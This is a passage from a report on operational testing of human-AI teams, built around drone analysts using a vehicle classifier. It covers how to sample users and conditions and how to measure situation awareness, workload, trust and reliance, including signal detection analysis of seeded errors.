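Statistical significance is weaker evidence in a simulation than in a trial with soldiers, because modellers can add runs until even a trivial difference passes the test. The larger weakness is that no people took part. The delegation rule, for instance, makes the simulated person warier after a long run of clear roads, but a real person might well stop looking closely. An allocation that does well under the first assumption could do badly under the second. Singh's dissertation reports that some allocations were sensitive to changes in trust between human and AI, which makes the choice of rule important.

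Singh proposes using such simulations to choose which allocations to test with people. Building one requires a diagram of the workflow, estimates of how well the human and the AI do each task, a range of expected environments and an agreed description of how the two interact. Screening allocations seems the right use for these simulations, because a programme that can run trials of only two could first drop the obviously weak ones. However, a bad estimate of human behaviour could lead it to drop a good one.

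### Choosing the users

US law requires typical users in operational tests. The CDAO also advises testers to judge the quality of training with representative warfighters rather than engineers, contractors or "golden" crews, which are picked because they are unusually good. Units have reason to send a golden crew, since senior officers may be watching and no unit wants to cause a programme to fail.

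Testing with a golden crew can raise the score considerably. Suppose the classifier is 90% accurate. Picked analysts correct 80% of its wrong labels and wrongly change 1% of the right ones, so 97.1% of the final labels are right. Typical analysts correct 50% and wrongly change 3%, which gives 92.3%. If the test used picked analysts, the unit would see 97.1% in the report, but its typical analysts would make more than two and a half times as many errors in the field as that figure implies.

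To avoid this, testers can write down who the future users are and which differences between them probably matter, such as experience with drone video or with earlier versions of the classifier. They then draw lots within each group to fill the places, which stops a commander from choosing favourites. If a unit has 10 experienced analysts and 30 new ones, a trial with eight places would take two experienced analysts and six new ones. Testers should also record who dropped out and who replaced them, and give everyone the same course that later users will get, because extra coaching can make a typical crew unusually skilled.

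A proportional sample can still include too few of the users a commander is most worried about. If one weak analyst could cause a disaster, testers may want to recruit extra novices and report their results separately. Early in development, a less representative group is acceptable. The Department of Defense guidebook describes having operational users try systems early and often, so that they can improve the interface and help work out how to use the system. A few willing analysts can identify a confusing button even if their scores would not predict how other analysts would perform.

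### Sampling the conditions

The number of possible test conditions grows quickly as factors are added. If the drone unit works over farmland, desert and towns, with rested or tired analysts, with a good or poor video link, and with or without enemy decoys, there are 3 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 24 combinations. Testing each analyst for one hour in every combination would take three eight-hour days per analyst.

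Changing one condition at a time from a standard case would take only six sessions, but it would miss conditions that do more harm together than their separate effects would suggest. An analyst may cope with either fatigue or a broken picture alone, yet miss nearly everything when facing both. The interactions in the minefield simulation are a reason to take this possibility seriously. One compromise is to run the six sessions and add the combinations that are especially common or dangerous.

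Testers often want to study a rare condition more than its frequency would justify. Suppose the link is poor on one mission in ten, and the team labels 96% of items correctly on a good link and 80% on a poor one. If testers spend half the trial on each condition, the plain average is 88%. Weighted by how often each condition occurs, the average is 94.4%. The weighted figure better predicts accuracy over a year of missions, but a commander whose link is poor needs to know the 80% figure.

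Each condition also has to be realistic enough to cause the problem it represents. Testers who want to study fatigue should measure the last hour of a real shift, since a rested analyst cannot reproduce the effects of fatigue by acting tired. A degraded link should drop frames and delay the video as the real one does. An adversary is harder to reproduce, because an enemy watches what works and changes tactics. If decoys stand in the same field every day, the test mostly measures whether the analyst remembers them. It is better to give an opposing team vehicles, netting and decoys, and let it decide how to fool the drone.

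The guidebook warns programmes that reviewers who decide whether a system is ready for operational testing will look for significant shifts in performance, particularly where the test conditions barely changed. For example, if a slightly lower camera angle halves the number of vehicles found, the list of conditions probably needs to include camera angle.

### Free play and unplanned uses

Scripted sessions can only test uses that somebody has thought of. In a free-play session, participants get a mission and the equipment but no script, and observers watch what they do. The CDAO recommends setting aside resources for free play in which emergent behaviour, meaning behaviour that nobody designed and that comes from interactions between parts of a system, can arise from any person or machine taking part. It also recommends following up whatever emerges.

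US guidance gives the example of an aid designed to warn of threats that its users employ to find targets. The software is the same in both uses, but a false alarm has very different consequences. Developers of a warning aid will usually accept many false alarms to avoid missing a real threat. If nearly all the alarms are false, as in the earlier example of rare hostile vehicles, people who use them as warnings will take cover unnecessarily, but people who use them to choose targets could kill many harmless people.

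The drone unit might find that analysts have started treating a road without labels as safe, although the classifier detects only vehicles, not mines or people on foot. An observer who notices this can ask the analysts afterwards why they did it. The unit can then forbid the use, change the software to prevent it, or accept it and test it properly with a separate script.

Unplanned uses can also be good. Singh's dissertation examines how crews adapted the C-130 to many missions and how forces adapted many aircraft to close air support in the 1991 Gulf War. Singh concludes that operators who change how they use a system can sometimes do more to meet unexpected needs than modular parts designed for easy replacement. Testers who treat every departure from the manual as an error might therefore suppress adaptations the force needs.

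Free play can miss rare behaviour. If an odd use turns up in one session in 20, ten sessions will miss it about 60% of the time (0.95^10). The CDAO also acknowledges that there is no ready-made measure of emergence. SERC's *2025 AI4SE SE4AI Final Report* (2026) lists unpredictable emergent behaviour as common in designs that combine humans and AI, but Google's Gemini helped to generate that list, so it is weak evidence of how common the behaviour is. A few sessions are still useful, because reviewers will want to know whether emergent behaviour has occurred, under which conditions and why, and how operators will detect and stop it if it is harmful.

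### From "95% accuracy" to a team requirement

Once testers have settled the tasks, roles, users and conditions, they can replace a requirement such as "the classifier shall be 95% accurate". That sentence leaves out the analyst, the footage and the time available, and with rare targets a team could exceed 95% without finding any. For an approver in the drone unit, a better version might read:

> Testers shall draw analysts by lot from the units that will use the system. The analysts shall complete the standard course and then work four-hour shifts with the classifier on their units' equipment. Analysts and classifier together shall report at least 90% of hostile vehicles within 30 seconds of their appearance on screen and wrongly report no more than five harmless vehicles per shift. They shall meet these limits over farmland, desert and towns, in the last hour of a shift, on a video link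 that loses frames, and against an opposing team that uses decoys. They shall also find more hostile vehicles than similar analysts without the classifier.

The numbers should come from the mission. The 90% minimum depends on how many missed vehicles the unit can survive, and the limit of five false reports depends on how many its patrols can investigate. Both requirements are needed because a team could easily meet the first alone by reporting every vehicle, or the second alone by reporting none.

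One reason not to fix such numbers too early is that machine learning developers usually train several models before they find a good one, and the guidebook cautions that premature evaluation criteria can get in the way of this. But a programme that sets its limits after seeing the results can choose limits that its system already meets. It could agree the measures, users and conditions at the start, adjust the limits after early trials with users, and freeze them before the final trial.

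The guidebook also asks for requirements that testers can check with a viable test programme, not only in principle. The draft above would take a long time to test. If an analyst sees 500 vehicles in a shift and one in 1,000 is hostile, a hostile vehicle appears every second shift on average, and collecting 50 of them would take about 100 shifts for each condition. Testers can add hostile vehicles to shorten the trial, but analysts who see targets more often may watch more carefully. The requirement should therefore state how often hostile vehicles appear in the trial, and the unit should expect to find somewhat fewer than 90% of them on a quiet road.

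## Measuring what operators understand, notice and can handle

Suppose the drone unit runs its trial, and the analysts and classifier together report only 80% of the hostile vehicles instead of the required 90%. The unit knows the team failed but not what to fix. The analysts may have believed the classifier could see through camouflage netting. They may have lost track of which road the drone was over, had too many labels to check, or pressed the wrong button. Better training would help with the first problem but not the last, so testers also need to measure what happens between the classifier's output and the analyst's decision.

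### The Pentagon's framework

In May 2024, the CDAO announced its April 2024 framework for testing human systems integration, along with three others on AI models, systems integration and operational testing (CDAO, 2024). The human systems integration framework lists thirteen concepts for testers to assess, including mental models, situation awareness, workload, usability, training quality and trust, which has its own scales. Testers are meant to combine observed behaviour, surveys and interviews, because each method leaves gaps that the others can partly fill.

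| Evidence | Example from the drone unit | What it can show | What it cannot show |
|---|---|---|---|
| Behaviour | A log of accepted and overturned labels, with times | What analysts did and how quickly | Why they did it: a fast "accept" may reflect skill or inattention |
| Survey | Ratings of effort after each shift | How the work felt, in a form testers can compare across people and versions | Whether the feeling matches the facts, or what to change |
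| Interview | Questions about three labels the analyst overturned | Reasons, and problems nobody expected | How common a problem is, or whether the analyst remembers the reason correctly |

Disagreement between surveys, logs and interviews is often useful. Suppose analysts rate the screen as easy to use in a survey, but the log shows them reversing one decision in ten within two seconds. In interviews, they explain that the "accept" and "overturn" buttons swap places when the video is enlarged. Evaluators would have missed this fault if they had relied on the survey, and could not have explained the reversals from the log alone.

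The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025) also warns that evaluating people and machines as a team takes more than questionnaires, and that traditional measures such as reaction time and accuracy may not capture how people perform in a complex setting. The guidebook covers machines that act physically and excludes decision aids like the drone classifier, but both warnings seem to apply equally to them.

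### Mental models and the system's limits

A mental model is an operator's own idea of how a system works, including where it fails. Asking analysts to predict what the classifier will do tests their mental model better than asking them to describe it, because a description depends partly on how well they talk.

Testers choose video clips that the analyst hasn't seen and run the classifier on them in advance. The analyst watches each clip without the label and predicts whether the classifier will label the object "vehicle" or "not a vehicle". The score is the share of correct predictions, which is only meaningful when compared with the score of someone who knows nothing about the classifier.

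That baseline can be surprisingly high. Suppose the classifier is 90% accurate, and an analyst who knows nothing about its weaknesses simply predicts whatever they see in the clip. If the analyst identifies 95% of objects correctly and their errors are unrelated to the classifier's, the prediction will match whenever both are right or both are wrong:

0.90 × 0.95 + 0.10 × 0.05 = 86%

An analyst who scores 86% may therefore have no mental model of the classifier. To avoid this, testers can use equal numbers of clips that the classifier gets right and wrong. The same analyst would then match 95% of the first group and 5% of the second, for a score of 50%. Suppose another analyst predicts the classifier's label on 40 of the 50 clips it gets right and 35 of the 50 it gets wrong. This analyst scores 75%, well above the 50% baseline, and evidently knows something about when the classifier fails.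 With only 20 clips, the margin of error on that score would be about plus or minus 19 points, so a short quiz cannot distinguish a good mental model from a mediocre one.

Analysts should not learn the answers during the test, or they may conclude that the classifier is wrong half the time. Testers can also ask analysts afterwards to explain their predictions. An analyst might correctly predict failures at night but blame the darkness, when the cause is that parked vehicles have cooled and no longer stand out on the infrared camera. The analyst would then be too suspicious of the classifier when a warm truck drives past at midnight.

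Knowing the limits does not guarantee acting on them, and an analyst who predicts errors well in a quiet room may still accept them on a busy shift. Comparing the prediction score with the correction rate, *c*, helps to separate the two problems. If both are low, the analyst probably needs better training. If only *c* is low, the trouble is more likely to be time, workload or the screen. (A software update can also make a good mental model out of date.)

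### Situation awareness

Whereas a mental model concerns how the system works, situation awareness concerns what is happening now. The most widely used definition comes from Mica Endsley, an engineer who divided it into three levels. For the drone analyst, they might look like this:

| Level | What it involves | Sample question |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Perception | Noticing what matters | How many vehicles are on the northern road? |
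| 2. Comprehension | Understanding what it means for the task | Which vehicle has left the convoy? |
| 3. Projection | Anticipating what comes next | Which vehicle will reach the bridge first? |

With an AI system, the questions should cover the machine too. For example, testers might ask operators which current label is least certain, or whether the classifier will still work when the drone crosses the snow line.

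Testers cannot safely infer awareness from results. Good awareness makes good decisions more likely but does not guarantee them, and a lucky analyst may do well without it. *Scientific Measurement of Situation Awareness in Operational Testing* (Green, Armstrong and Mantua, 2023) describes an experiment by Endsley in which an operator had less level 2 awareness, meaning understanding of the situation, under full automation than under partial automation or none. The drone unit's analysts may similarly see every label and still not grasp what the vehicles are doing.

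The best-known way to measure awareness directly is the Situation Awareness Global Assessment Technique (SAGAT), which Endsley introduced in 1988. The testers first interview experienced operators to list their goals, the decisions that serve each goal and the information that each decision requires, then write questions about that information. During a simulated mission, they freeze the action and blank the screens at random moments, because operators who expect a freeze can memorise what is displayed. The operator answers a few questions from memory before the mission resumes, and the testers later compare the answers with the simulator's record. The score is the percentage of correct answers, preferably calculated separately for each level of awareness.

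The Situation Present Assessment Method (SPAM) leaves the mission running. A signal alerts the analyst that a question is waiting, and the analyst accepts it when they have time. The displays stay visible, so the main measure is how long a correct answer takes. An analyst who knows where the convoy is, or where to look for it, will answer quickly. This is closer to ordinary work than answering from memory, but analysts can postpone questions until they are less busy, when their awareness is likely to be better.

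*Measuring Situation Awareness* (2026), a review of earlier reviews, is the most comprehensive comparison of these methods. It covers 14 systematic reviews, selected from 2,254 articles, which together include at least 477 studies and 38 measurement tools. SAGAT had the strongest evidence of validity. It detected a difference in awareness, such as between two displays, in 85.5% of the 152 studies where theory predicted one. In the 64 studies that used SAGAT as intended, with real freezes and enough participants, the rate was 94%. SPAM's rate was 64%. Six of 15 studies found that SPAM harmed performance or increased workload. None of the 11 studies that checked SAGAT for these effects found them, although other reviews describe the freezes as intrusive.

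The researchers recommend SAGAT as current best practice, with other tools for particular settings. But most of these figures come from Endsley's reviews, which rate her own method, SAGAT, above its main rival, SPAM. Detection rates also depend on whether the predicted differences were real, and journals may be less willing to publish a study that found none. Green and colleagues cite two meta-analyses, one by Endsley and one by other researchers, as evidence that SAGAT and SPAM predict performance about equally well. It seems safe to conclude that questions with checkable answers work, but there is weaker evidence that freezing the simulation to ask them is much better than asking during the mission.

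### Why self-ratings fall short

Many operational tests rely on surveys instead, because they are cheap and don't interrupt the mission. The usual choice is the Situation Awareness Rating Technique (SART). Operators rate how well they understood the situation (U), how much attention it demanded (D) and how much attention they had to give (S), and the score is:

SART = U − (D − S)

Two of the three terms are about attention, so critics say that SART largely measures workload. A more basic problem is that an analyst who has missed a vehicle doesn't know that they missed it, so self-ratings measure perceived awareness. These ratings also tend to follow results, since people who have just succeeded may assume they understood the situation. Most studies that compared SART with direct questions found no significant correlation.

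Perceived awareness is still worth recording alongside actual awareness. An analyst who gets half the SAGAT questions wrong will probably look again or ask a colleague if they realise it, but probably not if they feel certain.

Ratings by expert observers avoid the analyst's own bias, but observers see only behaviour. One observer scale for infantry leaders agreed with SAGAT, which is encouraging, but the study had only 14 participants.

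Direct questions are hard to use in an operational test because testers can't pause a real drone or a real enemy to ask them. Green and colleagues suggest asking some of the participants in a separate session, either in a simulator or in a field exercise lasting less than a day. They also propose scoring reports that units already produce. Commanders list the "essential elements of information" they need about the enemy, and testers who know the true situation can check the reports they receive. For the drone unit, testers might count how many of 50 known elements the analysts reported, how many reports were correct, and how long each took after the analysts opened the video. Scoring these reports preserves realism, but Green and colleagues stress that nobody has validated the method. It would also mix awareness with other parts of the job, since a bad radio link might delay a report.

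### Workload

Workload is how much of an operator's capacity a task uses. The standard survey is the NASA Task Load Index, or NASA-TLX, which researchers at the US space agency developed in the 1980s. After a task, the operator rates six aspects of it from 0 to 100. The operator then sees the aspects in pairs, 15 pairs in all, and picks the one in each pair that contributed more to the workload. The number of times an aspect wins is its weight (w), and the overall score is the weighted average of the ratings (r):

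TLX = Σ(w × r) / 15

A drone analyst's form after a busy shift might look like this:

| Aspect | Rating | Weight | Weight × rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mental demand | 80 | 5 | 400 |
| Physical demand | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Time pressure | 90 | 4 | 360 |
| Performance (0 is perfect, 100 is failure) | 40 | 3 | 120 |
| Effort | 60 | 2 | 120 |
| Frustration | 50 | 1 | 50 |
| Total | | 15 | 1,050 |

The score is 1,050 / 15 = 70. Many testers skip the paired comparisons and take the plain average of the ratings, which here is 55. The two scores differ mainly because this analyst works sitting down and gives physical demand no weight. Either version is usable, but a programme that switches between them could appear to have cut workload without changing anything.

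No score marks the point where work becomes unsafe, and two analysts may rate the same workload 70 and 50. The index is best for comparing the same people under different conditions, such as with and without the classifier. A single middling score at the end of a four-hour shift can also hide a dangerous half hour of chaos in a shift that was otherwise dull. Testers can ask for ratings after each phase instead, but people answer carelessly if they have to fill in too many forms.

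A secondary task measures spare capacity more directly. The analyst checks labels as usual but also presses a key whenever a tone sounds. Suppose the analyst responds in half a second at six objects a minute, but at 15 objects a minute takes two seconds and misses a third of the tones. Label accuracy may be the same at both rates, but at the faster rate the analyst has little capacity left for an emergency. The tones can disrupt the main task, so a secondary task that is already part of the job, such as answering routine radio calls, is better.

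Workload can be too low as well as too high. Overloaded analysts skip checks and stop searching the edges of the picture. Underloaded analysts let their attention drift, and may need time to work out what is happening when an event occurs. If the classifier reduces an analyst's TLX score from 70 to 30, it may have removed tedious work, or the analyst may have stopped checking. The log can help distinguish the two, because *c* should also fall if the analyst has stopped checking. Watching for a rare event can be tiring even when nothing happens.

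### Usability and training quality

The System Usability Scale has been a standard survey of usability since the 1980s. Users mark ten statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). The odd-numbered statements are favourable (for example, that the system is easy to use), and the even-numbered ones are unfavourable. Each favourable statement contributes its mark minus 1, each unfavourable statement contributes 5 minus its mark, and the sum is multiplied by 2.5 to give a score from 0 to 100. An analyst who marks every favourable statement 4 and every unfavourable one 2 gives the system 75. Typical products score in the high 60s, and the scores are not percentages.

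The scale is quick and allows comparison with older systems, but it doesn't identify what is wrong with the screen. It also predates modern AI. A system with one large "accept all" button might score extremely well, even though the button would defeat the purpose of having an analyst. Testers therefore also record how long tasks take, which errors users make and where they ask for help.

The Institute for Defense Analyses, a research centre that supports Pentagon testing, developed the Operational Assessment of Training Scale. It asks users how relevant the training was and how well it prepared them. Like other surveys, it measures opinion, and new analysts may not yet know what the course left out. A stronger test is to have them do the prediction exercise before and after the course. If their score stays near 50% on a balanced set of clips, the course has not taught them when the classifier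 fails.

Usability problems and training problems can also mask each other. A three-week course may make a confusing screen seem fine until someone who hasn't taken it has to replace an analyst at short notice. If errors are common at first but disappear with practice, the unit can either improve the screen or lengthen the course. If experienced analysts still make them, the screen is more likely to be the cause.

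### Eye tracking and other bodily measures

Eye trackers, heart monitors and electrodes that record brain activity (EEG) can collect data throughout a mission without asking the analyst anything, so the data don't depend on the analyst's memory or honesty. The difficulty is that testers have to infer the analyst's mental state from physical measurements such as pupil size.

Eye tracking is better at showing that an analyst did not check something than that they did. An analyst whose gaze never came near a truck almost certainly didn't check it, but one who looked at it for a second may have recognised it or may have been thinking about something else. Eye tracking therefore mostly captures level 1 of situation awareness. *Measuring Situation Awareness* reports that four of ten studies comparing eye tracking with SAGAT or a variant found a significant correlation with at least one eye measure.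 This is modest evidence, particularly since a study that tries several eye measures is more likely to find a correlation by chance.

Other signals have more than one possible cause. In two of three studies, a higher heart rate was associated with better SAGAT scores, but heart rate also varies with workload. Pupils respond to light as well as to effort, and eye tracking is less reliable outside the laboratory. All three EEG studies found a correlation with awareness, but three studies are too few to justify equipping a unit with EEG sensors.

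As with alarms for rare hostile vehicles, even a fairly good signal can mislead if the state it detects is uncommon. Suppose an alarm based on pupil size sounds in 80% of the minutes when an analyst is overloaded and 20% of other minutes, and the analyst is overloaded 10% of the time. In 100 minutes, it would sound in 8 overloaded minutes and 18 normal ones, so about 69% of the alarms would be false. Testers could still use such alarms to choose moments to ask about in an interview, but should not use them to decide that an analyst was overloaded. Storing medical data on soldiers also creates privacy duties that mostly don't arise with a keyboard log.

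### Testing whether an explanation helps

Many AI systems offer some explanation of their output. The drone classifier might outline the pixels that most influenced a label or display "wheels visible, 87% confident". Analysts often say they like these explanations, but that does not mean the explanations improve their decisions.

To test the explanation, testers compare decisions made with and without it, separating cases where the AI is right from those where it is wrong. Each analyst might label two matched sets of clips, one with explanations and one without. Half the analysts start with explanations and half without, so that practice doesn't favour either version. The testers then calculate the correction rate, *c*, and the wrongful override rate, *o*, for both versions. The table applies invented results for two explanations to 1,000 labels from a classifier that is 90% accurate.

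| | No explanation | Explanation A | Explanation B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correction rate (c) | 40% | 30% | 60% |
| Wrongful override rate (o) | 5% | 1% | 5% |
| AI errors that remain | 60 | 70 | 40 |
| Right labels the analyst spoils | 45 | 9 | 45 |
| Team accuracy | 89.5% | 92.1% | 91.5% |

Analysts are most accurate with Explanation A, but that is because it makes them accept more of the classifier's labels, right or wrong. Explanation B helps them recognise the classifier's mistakes. A unit worried about missed vehicles or wrongly labelled sheds may prefer B despite its slightly lower accuracy. If the testers had used only clips that the classifier gets right, the results would have strongly favoured A and shown no benefit from B.

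A third version with a fake explanation, such as outlines around random pixels, would help to show why acceptance rises. If analysts also accept more labels when shown the fake explanation, they are responding to the presence of an explanation rather than its content. Explanations also take time to read. At 12 objects a minute, spending one second on each explanation uses all 12 of the analyst's spare seconds per minute.

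Past experiments give little reason to assume that explanations help. Vaccaro and colleagues' 2024 analysis found no significant difference in the performance of human-AI combinations whether or not the AI explained its output. Berger and colleagues found hints in a re-analysis that feedback on answers may change this. A programme that wants to claim its own explanations help will have to run its own comparison of performance with and without them.

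### Whether the scales measure anything real

Some researchers doubt that situation awareness is a single thing. Nadine Sarter and David Woods suggested in 1995 that it is just a label for various mental activities. Others argue that perception, comprehension and projection are too intertwined to score separately, or that awareness belongs to the whole system of people, tools and screens. On this last view, a drone analyst who can't remember where the convoy is may be aware enough if the map shows it. The analyst would still lose marks under SAGAT, which hides the map during questioning, but not under SPAM, which leaves it visible.

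Defenders of SAGAT can point to its record of detecting expected differences, but the evidence that it gives consistent results is weaker. One review looked for such evidence in five studies and found it in only two, both of low quality. SAGAT also failed to predict performance in sport, perhaps because physical ability matters so much there.

The dispute over workload is partly about the arithmetic behind NASA-TLX scores. Critics object that a step from 20 to 40 may not mean the same as one from 60 to 80, and that averaging frustration with time pressure gives a number with no clear meaning. Defenders usually reply that scores generally rise when testers make a task harder. Reporting the six ratings alongside the total meets part of the objection, because a commander who sees only a total of 55 cannot tell whether to reduce time pressure or something else.

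Even a valid scale may not suit a military test. The CDAO acknowledges in its framework that several of its thirteen concepts lack instruments suited to military testing, and the Department of Defense calls its measures of human-autonomy teams neither comprehensive nor mature. In *Situation Awareness Measurement*, Salmon, Stanton and colleagues had already noted a lack of techniques made specifically for military command and control. Much of the later evidence comes from other settings. Of the 38 awareness tools in the 2026 review, researchers have used 26 with healthcare workers and only nine with pilots. *Advancing Human-Machine Teaming* (Chen, Yoon and colleagues, 2025) cites a review of 76 studies of human-autonomy teams, most of which took place in laboratories.

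For now, these measures are better for finding out why a team failed than for deciding whether it passed. A unit that has to adapt a measure can first test it by running a few analysts through the same simulated mission with and without the map. Removing the map should certainly affect how well they follow the convoy, so if their awareness scores don't change, the questions need rewriting before the trial begins.

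## Measuring trust and reliance

Trust is the belief that a system can be depended on, and reliance is the act of depending on it. An analyst may accept a classifier's wrong labels because they trust it too much, or overturn correct ones because they trust it too little. Too much trust can cause errors even when the analyst knows how the classifier works, is following a convoy closely and has time to spare. Testers look for calibrated trust, which means that reliance rises and falls with how well the system performs in the conditions at hand. The Department of Defense lists calibrated trust among the areas that developmental tests of AI should cover.

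Trusting automation too much and trusting it too little have both contributed to deaths. In 2003, two accidents with Patriot air defence missiles killed three people. Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, blame an error in an automated aid, further failures by people and machines, and a habit of defaulting to the automated settings. In 1988, the USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner. According to Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, the ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew rejected that identification under extreme stress. More trust in automation might have saved the airliner, but it would probably have made accidents like the Patriot ones more likely.

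The US Air Force's current debate is mostly about how to increase trust. Tucker (2026), in *Will airmen trust AI?*, reports that leaders and operators will need new doctrine, training and permissions to become comfortable with AI agents. At a conference in September 2026, Michael Hiatt of the counter-drone company Epirus called trust crucial when an airman has only seconds to respond to a threat. Barrett (2026), in *‘It’s not science fiction’*, reports that Hiatt wants humans to begin "in the loop" and eventually just start the loop and step outside it. Frank Kendall, a former Secretary of the Air Force, expects simulations and exercises to increase operators' trust in drone wingmen.

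Hiatt has a product to sell, but he is right that checking a good system can take time an airman doesn't have. But his example covers only the case where the weapon should fire. If the approaching drone is friendly, the airman needs to hold fire. Simulations in which the system never fails would probably raise trust whether or not the system deserves it. To calibrate trust, simulations would have to include failures, and testers would have to check that airmen rely on the system less in the conditions that cause those failures.

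### What trust surveys measure

The Institute for Defense Analyses developed the Trust of Automated Systems Test (TOAST), a survey in which operators rate nine statements, four about whether they understand how the system should work and five about how well they expect it to perform. Wojton, Porter and colleagues validated the scale in 2020 on a military-affiliated sample and a civilian one. In both samples, answers clustered into the two intended groups of statements, and TOAST scores predicted scores on measures of related concepts. This is decent evidence that TOAST measures a real attitude, but not that the attitude affects what people do.

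Testers should report the two parts separately. Suppose ratings run from 1 to 7. One analyst averages 6 on understanding and 3 on performance, while another averages 3 and 5.4. Both have an overall score of 4.3, but the first analyst knows the classifier well and thinks it is poor, whereas the second barely knows it and thinks it is good. (The understanding score is also a self-rating, so an analyst with a wrong mental model can score highly.)

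Trust also covers more than performance. *AI, Trust, and Teaming* (Wood, 2026) cites research by Bertram Malle and Daniel Ullman, who found that the words people use about trust fall into four groups: reliable, capable, sincere and ethical. Wood describes a weapon that reliably hits enemy vehicles regardless of nearby civilians. Another may strike less reliably because its safeguards hold it back. Asking which is more trustworthy puts two different qualities on one scale. The mission also matters, since a highly lethal drone may suit a regular army unit but not a peacekeeping force.

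Jian, Bisantz and Drury published the most popular trust survey in 2000, before TOAST. The HRI Scale Database's *Trust in Automation* (2025) lists several weaknesses in how they built it. They tested single words but did not report how they turned these into the statements in the final survey. They also treated trust and distrust as opposite ends of a single scale. Later analyses suggest that the two are separate but related, and the Army Research Laboratory (2024) has re-analysed trust data using two factors. Rewording a survey to suit a particular unit doesn't solve such problems because, as the *Systematic Review of the Use and Modification* (2025) warns, changes can easily undo its validation.

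Even a well-built survey may not predict behaviour. Porter and Fealing (2022), in *Predicting Trust in Automated Systems*, asked 294 people recruited online to sort pictures of full cartridges and empty casings. Participants could sort the pictures themselves or leave it to an automated aid called Helper, which was 90% accurate for about half of them and 60% accurate for the rest. They first chose whether to use Helper for each picture. They then chose for blocks of four, with varying penalties for mistakes, which showed how much risk they would take before preferring to work manually.

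How much participants relied on Helper did not correlate with their final TOAST scores, possibly because people rely on systems for reasons other than trust. Porter and Fealing point out that someone may use an aid out of boredom, or because the job is too strenuous to do alone. The participants were online workers who earned a dollar or two, so soldiers with more at stake might behave differently. But until a study with operators finds a correlation, a unit should not treat a good TOAST score as evidence of good reliance.

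Participants took about 15 pictures on average to settle into a steady pattern of use, so testers should analyse the first part of a trial separately. Drone analysts may take longer to settle because they seldom learn whether a label was right.

### Measuring reliance with seeded errors

To measure reliance directly, testers need to know which labels are wrong. They run the classifier on footage whose contents they have already verified, then select a mixture of correct labels and wrong ones, called seeded errors. The analyst works through the mixture without knowing which labels are wrong, and a log records every decision.

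Suppose the mixture has 440 labels, of which 40 are wrong. The analyst's log might look like this:

| | Overturned | Accepted | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong labels | 28 | 12 | 40 |
| Right labels | 4 | 396 | 400 |

The correction rate, c, is 28 / 40 = 70%, and the wrongful override rate, o, is 4 / 400 = 1%. These are estimates from few cases, so the 95% margin of error on c is about ±14 percentage points, and o could plausibly be anywhere from 0.3% to 2.5%.

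Testers should use errors the classifier actually makes. If they switch labels at random, the analyst may see a pond labelled "vehicle" and correct it at once, which makes c too high. The frequency of errors also matters. A review that Kahn and colleagues cite found that people accepted more bad advice from automation that was consistently accurate than from automation whose accuracy varied. As with extra hostile vehicles, extra errors will probably make analysts more alert than they are in the field. Long sessions with fewer errors reduce the problem but take more of the analysts' time.

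A low c may mean that the analyst trusts the classifier too much, or that the picture is too blurred to tell a truck from a shed. Testers can distinguish the two by showing analysts similar clips without labels. If analysts identify 85% of the objects correctly without labels but correct only 10% of the wrong labels on similar objects, the labels are probably misleading them. If they identify only half without labels, a clearer picture would help them more than a warning against trusting the classifier too much.

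### Separating discrimination from caution

An analyst can raise c simply by overturning more labels, but this also raises o. Signal detection theory, a standard way to analyse such decisions, gives separate measures of how well a person can tell wrong labels from right ones and how readily they overturn labels in general.

Imagine that each label gives the analyst some feeling of doubt. Wrong labels usually cause more doubt than right ones, but the two overlap. The theory assumes that doubt follows a bell curve for each group, with the same spread, and that the analyst overturns a label whenever doubt passes a fixed threshold. The distance between the centres of the two curves, in standard deviations, is d′ ("d-prime"):

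d′ = z(c) − z(o)

The function z converts a percentage into a position on a standard bell curve. For example, z(50%) is 0 because half the curve is below its centre, and z(1%) is −2.33. A d′ of 0 means that the analyst can't tell right labels from wrong ones at all. The bias term gives the position of the threshold relative to the midpoint between the curves:

bias = −[z(c) + z(o)] / 2

A positive bias means that the analyst is reluctant to overturn labels. These are the results for the two invented models from the earlier comparison, in which model A was 95% accurate and model B 90%:

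| | Model A's analyst | Model B's analyst |
|---|---|---|
| c | 10% | 70% |
| o | 3% | 1% |
| z(c) | −1.28 | 0.52 |
| z(o) | −1.88 | −2.33 |
| d′ | 0.60 | 2.85 |
| Bias | 1.58 | 0.90 |

Model A's analyst catches few errors, but ordering them to be more suspicious would make the team less accurate. With a d′ of 0.60, an analyst who caught half the wrong labels would also overturn about 27% of the right ones, and team accuracy would fall from 92.7% to about 71%. This analyst needs a better picture, better training or a model whose mistakes are easier to see.

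Some reluctance to override the model is sensible when most of its labels are right. If leaving an error uncorrected is as bad as overriding a correct label, accuracy is highest when the bias equals ln[a / (1 − a)] / d′, where a is the model's accuracy. For model B's analyst this is 0.77, fairly close to the actual 0.90. For model A's analyst it is 4.9, which in practice means accepting every label. If leaving an error uncorrected is much worse, the best bias is lower for both analysts.

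d′ can reflect how many labels an analyst checks, as well as their eyesight and skill. If model B's analyst ran short of time and accepted half the labels without looking, c would fall to 35% and o to 0.5%. This would lower d′ from 2.85 to 2.19 and raise the bias to 1.48, even though the analyst judged the labels they looked at as well as before. Also, z is infinite at 0% and 100%. A common fix is to add half a case to each count of overturned labels and one to each total.

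Rare targets cause a worse problem. In the earlier example with one hostile vehicle in 1,000, an analyst who dismissed every alarm without looking had a c of 99.9% and an o of 0.1%. This gives a very high d′ of about 6.2, even though the analyst found no hostile vehicles. Testers can avoid this by analysing alarms and non-alarms separately. This analyst overturns every alarm, right or wrong, so the analysis of alarms would show no ability to tell them apart.

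### Reliance in different conditions

Calibrated trust is about whether reliance changes with performance, so a single c and o for a whole trial can't show it. Testers have to calculate them for each condition. In this invented trial, analysts see the same number of labels in each type of terrain:

| Terrain | Classifier accuracy | Labels accepted | c | o | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Farmland | 95% | 96% | 70% | 1% | 2.85 |
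| Desert | 90% | 76% | 60% | 20% | 1.09 |
| Towns | 70% | 93% | 20% | 2% | 1.21 |
| Snow | 80% | 80% | 20% | 20% | 0 |

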